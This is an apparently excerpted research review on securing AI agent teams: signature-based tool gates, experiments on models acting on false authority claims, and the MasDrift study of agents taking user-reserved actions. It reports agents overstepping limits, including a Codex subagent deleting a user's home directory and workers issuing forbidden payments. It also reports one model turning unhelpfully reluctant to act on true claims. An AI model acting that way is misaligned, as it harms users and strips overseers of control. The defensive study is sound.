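A tool gate is ordinary software that checks a requested action against fixed rules before carrying it out. The gate in this study reads the signatures, not the agents' prose. If S is the set of different people or services whose valid signatures are on the proof, and 𝒬 is the list of sufficient groups, the gate accepts a request only if three conditions hold:

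- the signed claim matches this action, object, version and scope;
- the proof is recent enough;
- some group Q in 𝒬 has all its members in S, or Q ⊆ S.

Two signatures from the same person count as one. The gate protects the action only if there is no other way to carry it out. If the payments agent could also log in to the bank through a web browser, it could pay without any proof.

### The fewest signers who could authorise a false claim

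An attacker who controls enough signers can produce valid proof of a false claim. Zhu and colleagues call the smallest sufficient number the authority cut, κ. It is the size of the smallest group on the list:

κ = min |Q|, over all groups Q in 𝒬

If Ruth Keller alone can approve a refund, the list has one group with one member:

𝒬 = {{Keller}}, so κ = 1

An attacker who takes over her account can authorise any refund. Now suppose the shop requires any two of three managers, K, L and M:

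𝒬 = {{K, L}, {K, M}, {L, M}}, so κ = 2

With only L's account, the attacker has S = {L}, which contains none of the groups, so the gate refuses. With both L's and M's accounts, the attacker can produce a valid proof. If the shop lets its owner approve refunds alone, the list gains a group with one member and κ falls back to 1, however strict the rule for managers is. Adding relays between the managers and the tool doesn't change κ, because relays can't sign.

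The number is meaningful only if attackers can't forge signatures, each signer's credentials are under separate control, and honest signers don't approve false claims. If one password opens all three managers' accounts, an attacker has to steal only that password, and a customer who deceives two honest managers doesn't have to steal anything. The calculation also assumes that the gate can't check claims itself, for instance against the shop's records.

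Requiring more signatures may also make agents less useful. In one test with a two-of-three rule, Claude requested only 0.8% of the justified actions.

### How models respond to names and invalid proofs

Telling a model who sent a claim had mixed effects. Zhu and colleagues gave three models 60 tasks with different labels on the claim and counted how often each model chose the protected action when the claim was false:

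| Label on the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Words asserting authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Verified identity, with no right to approve | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope source | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Irrelevant data in the same format | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

Nemotron stopped acting on false claims when a verified identity was added, but its rate of acting on true claims also fell, from 56.7% to 0%. It had become more reluctant to act rather than better at judging claims. Irrelevant data also changed its behaviour greatly, so the verified identity may not have been the cause.

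In an earlier experiment, Claude and Nemotron acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the label showed both a verified identity and a delegated right to approve. They also acted on true claims more often, by a similar amount. The models had no way to tell true claims from false, so the label could only make them more or less willing to act. Labels that tell a model which claims software has verified may therefore help, but a developer can't rely on them to stop a payment.

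The gate gave a consistent result. In 48 tasks, the models received claims that were false and had invalid proofs, with 240 cases for each model:

| Model | Requested the action | Gate carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are there by design, because the gate rejects every invalid proof regardless of how the agent behaves. The experiment's main finding is how often some models would have acted without the gate. After each of the 257 refusals, the software showed the agent the true state of the case, and the agent chose a safe next step, such as asking for verification.

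The gate didn't stop false claims with valid proofs. In a test with Llama, none of the false requests were carried out when the attacker controlled fewer than κ signers, and all of them were when the attacker controlled κ or more. This confirms the calculation but is weak evidence about models in general. Claude and Nemotron were excluded from this test because they failed preliminary checks of their behaviour, which a cautious model can fail as well as a faulty one.

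Zhu and colleagues used artificial tasks, and the models and tasks differed between parts of their study. They tried to test messages, approvals and actions together from start to finish, but discarded the results because some relays had not forwarded messages in the required format. The study supports separating the three structures but doesn't show how often these failures happen in systems that companies use.

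### Restrictions that agents break without an attacker

An agent can exceed its authority even when no hostile text is involved. In July 2026 a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this case and reports that OpenAI traced it to an agent with full file-system access, which the user's request had never authorised.

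They then built 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work and reserves other actions for later approval. For example, an agent may prepare a batch of payments but must not issue them yet. The tools for both are available. The researchers gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of equal peers, and to hierarchies in which supervisors pass work down to the agents with the tools. The table shows averages for five models:

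| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Network of peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The third level of supervisors raised completed work by half a percentage point and unauthorised actions by 8.1 points. Mixed teams did worse still. Hierarchies took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks when the strong GPT-5.6 Sol supervised workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, compared with 1.0% when every agent ran on Sol and about 9% when every agent ran on Nano.

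Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to supervisors who weaken or omit the user's restriction when they restate a task. Of the restrictions that got lost, 88% were lost at the first hand-over. But these losses seem to explain only part of the problem. In the three-level hierarchy running on Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the model that judged the transcripts found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.3%. That model found five of six such losses in a comparison with human raters, so its mistakes probably don't explain the gap. Many workers seem to have received the restriction and broken it anyway.

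The paper compares two defences that could help in either case. In both, a separate model turns the user's request into a rule for each tool, and every call then needs a verdict of allow, ask the user or refuse. One defence stores the rules outside the team and checks every call against the original request. The other passes the rules down with the work, and each agent may narrow but not widen them.

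| | Checked against the original request | Passed down and narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a reserved action | 0.4% to 5.2% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Largest loss of completed tasks | 4.5 points | 36.3 points |
| Necessary calls blocked | Up to 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |

Passing the rules down prevented nearly all unauthorised actions, but largely because it also blocked many authorised ones. Supervisors couldn't foresee what the agents below them would need, and they removed too many permissions. PCM's grants might have the same problem if agents choose the new limits.

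Checking against the original request reduced completed work by 1.6 points on average. The reserved actions that still occurred did so mostly because the software asked for confirmation and the test automatically answered yes. When the researchers recalculated the results with every answer as no, the rate of reserved actions fell to 0.1% or less for the DeepSeek, Qwen and Nano teams. Completed work fell by at most another 1.1 points in five of the six teams, and by 5.8 points in the team that ran entirely on Sol. Results with a real user would fall between these two cases, depending on how carefully the user read the questions.

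### What agents lose when they share less

A developer might object that these limits remove the reason for using several agents, since agents are useful partly because they can read anything and pass on whatever seems relevant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* accepts part of this objection, since its patterns are designed to stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for security.

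Some of the experiments by Hagag and colleagues also support it. In the browser mesh, sharing every agent's full history raised the number of harmless tasks completed from 34 to 41 out of 42, and the number of harmful ones only from 7 to 8 out of 100. Withholding context can even make a system less safe, as it seems to have done with the specialists who saw only single clicks. But when the agents in the star for writing code shared everything, they completed fewer harmless tasks (38% instead of 48%) and more harmful ones (23.8% instead of 17.5%).

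The objection applies mainly to limits on what agents read. CaMeL loses a lot of performance because its planning model can't react to what the system finds. A tool gate lets agents discuss a ticket, change their plan and consult other documents, and intervenes only when one of them tries to act. The measured losses are smaller, averaging 1.6 points for checks against the original request in *MasDrift* and 8.6 points in *Bounded Agents*, which also checks calls at the tool. These figures come from different tasks and models, so the comparison is rough.

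A gate works best when a tool does one well-defined thing. Software can check a refund's order number, amount and approval, but it can't usefully check an instruction to click a point on a screen, because the same click might close a window or confirm a purchase. The Codex subagent had similarly general access and could delete any file the user could. Limiting it to the project folder would have contained the damage without anyone having to judge the command. For important actions, developers can therefore replace general access with narrow tools, and leave the general tools to agents that work on copies or in an isolated environment.

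Confidential information is a harder case, because sharing it can itself be the harm. In the ServiceNow demonstration, a private ticket was copied, and requiring permission for payments wouldn't have prevented that. The developer would have to require permission for any message that leaves the team or reaches someone with fewer access rights. That restricts some of the sharing that makes the agents useful, but a team with no access to confidential material wouldn't need the restriction.
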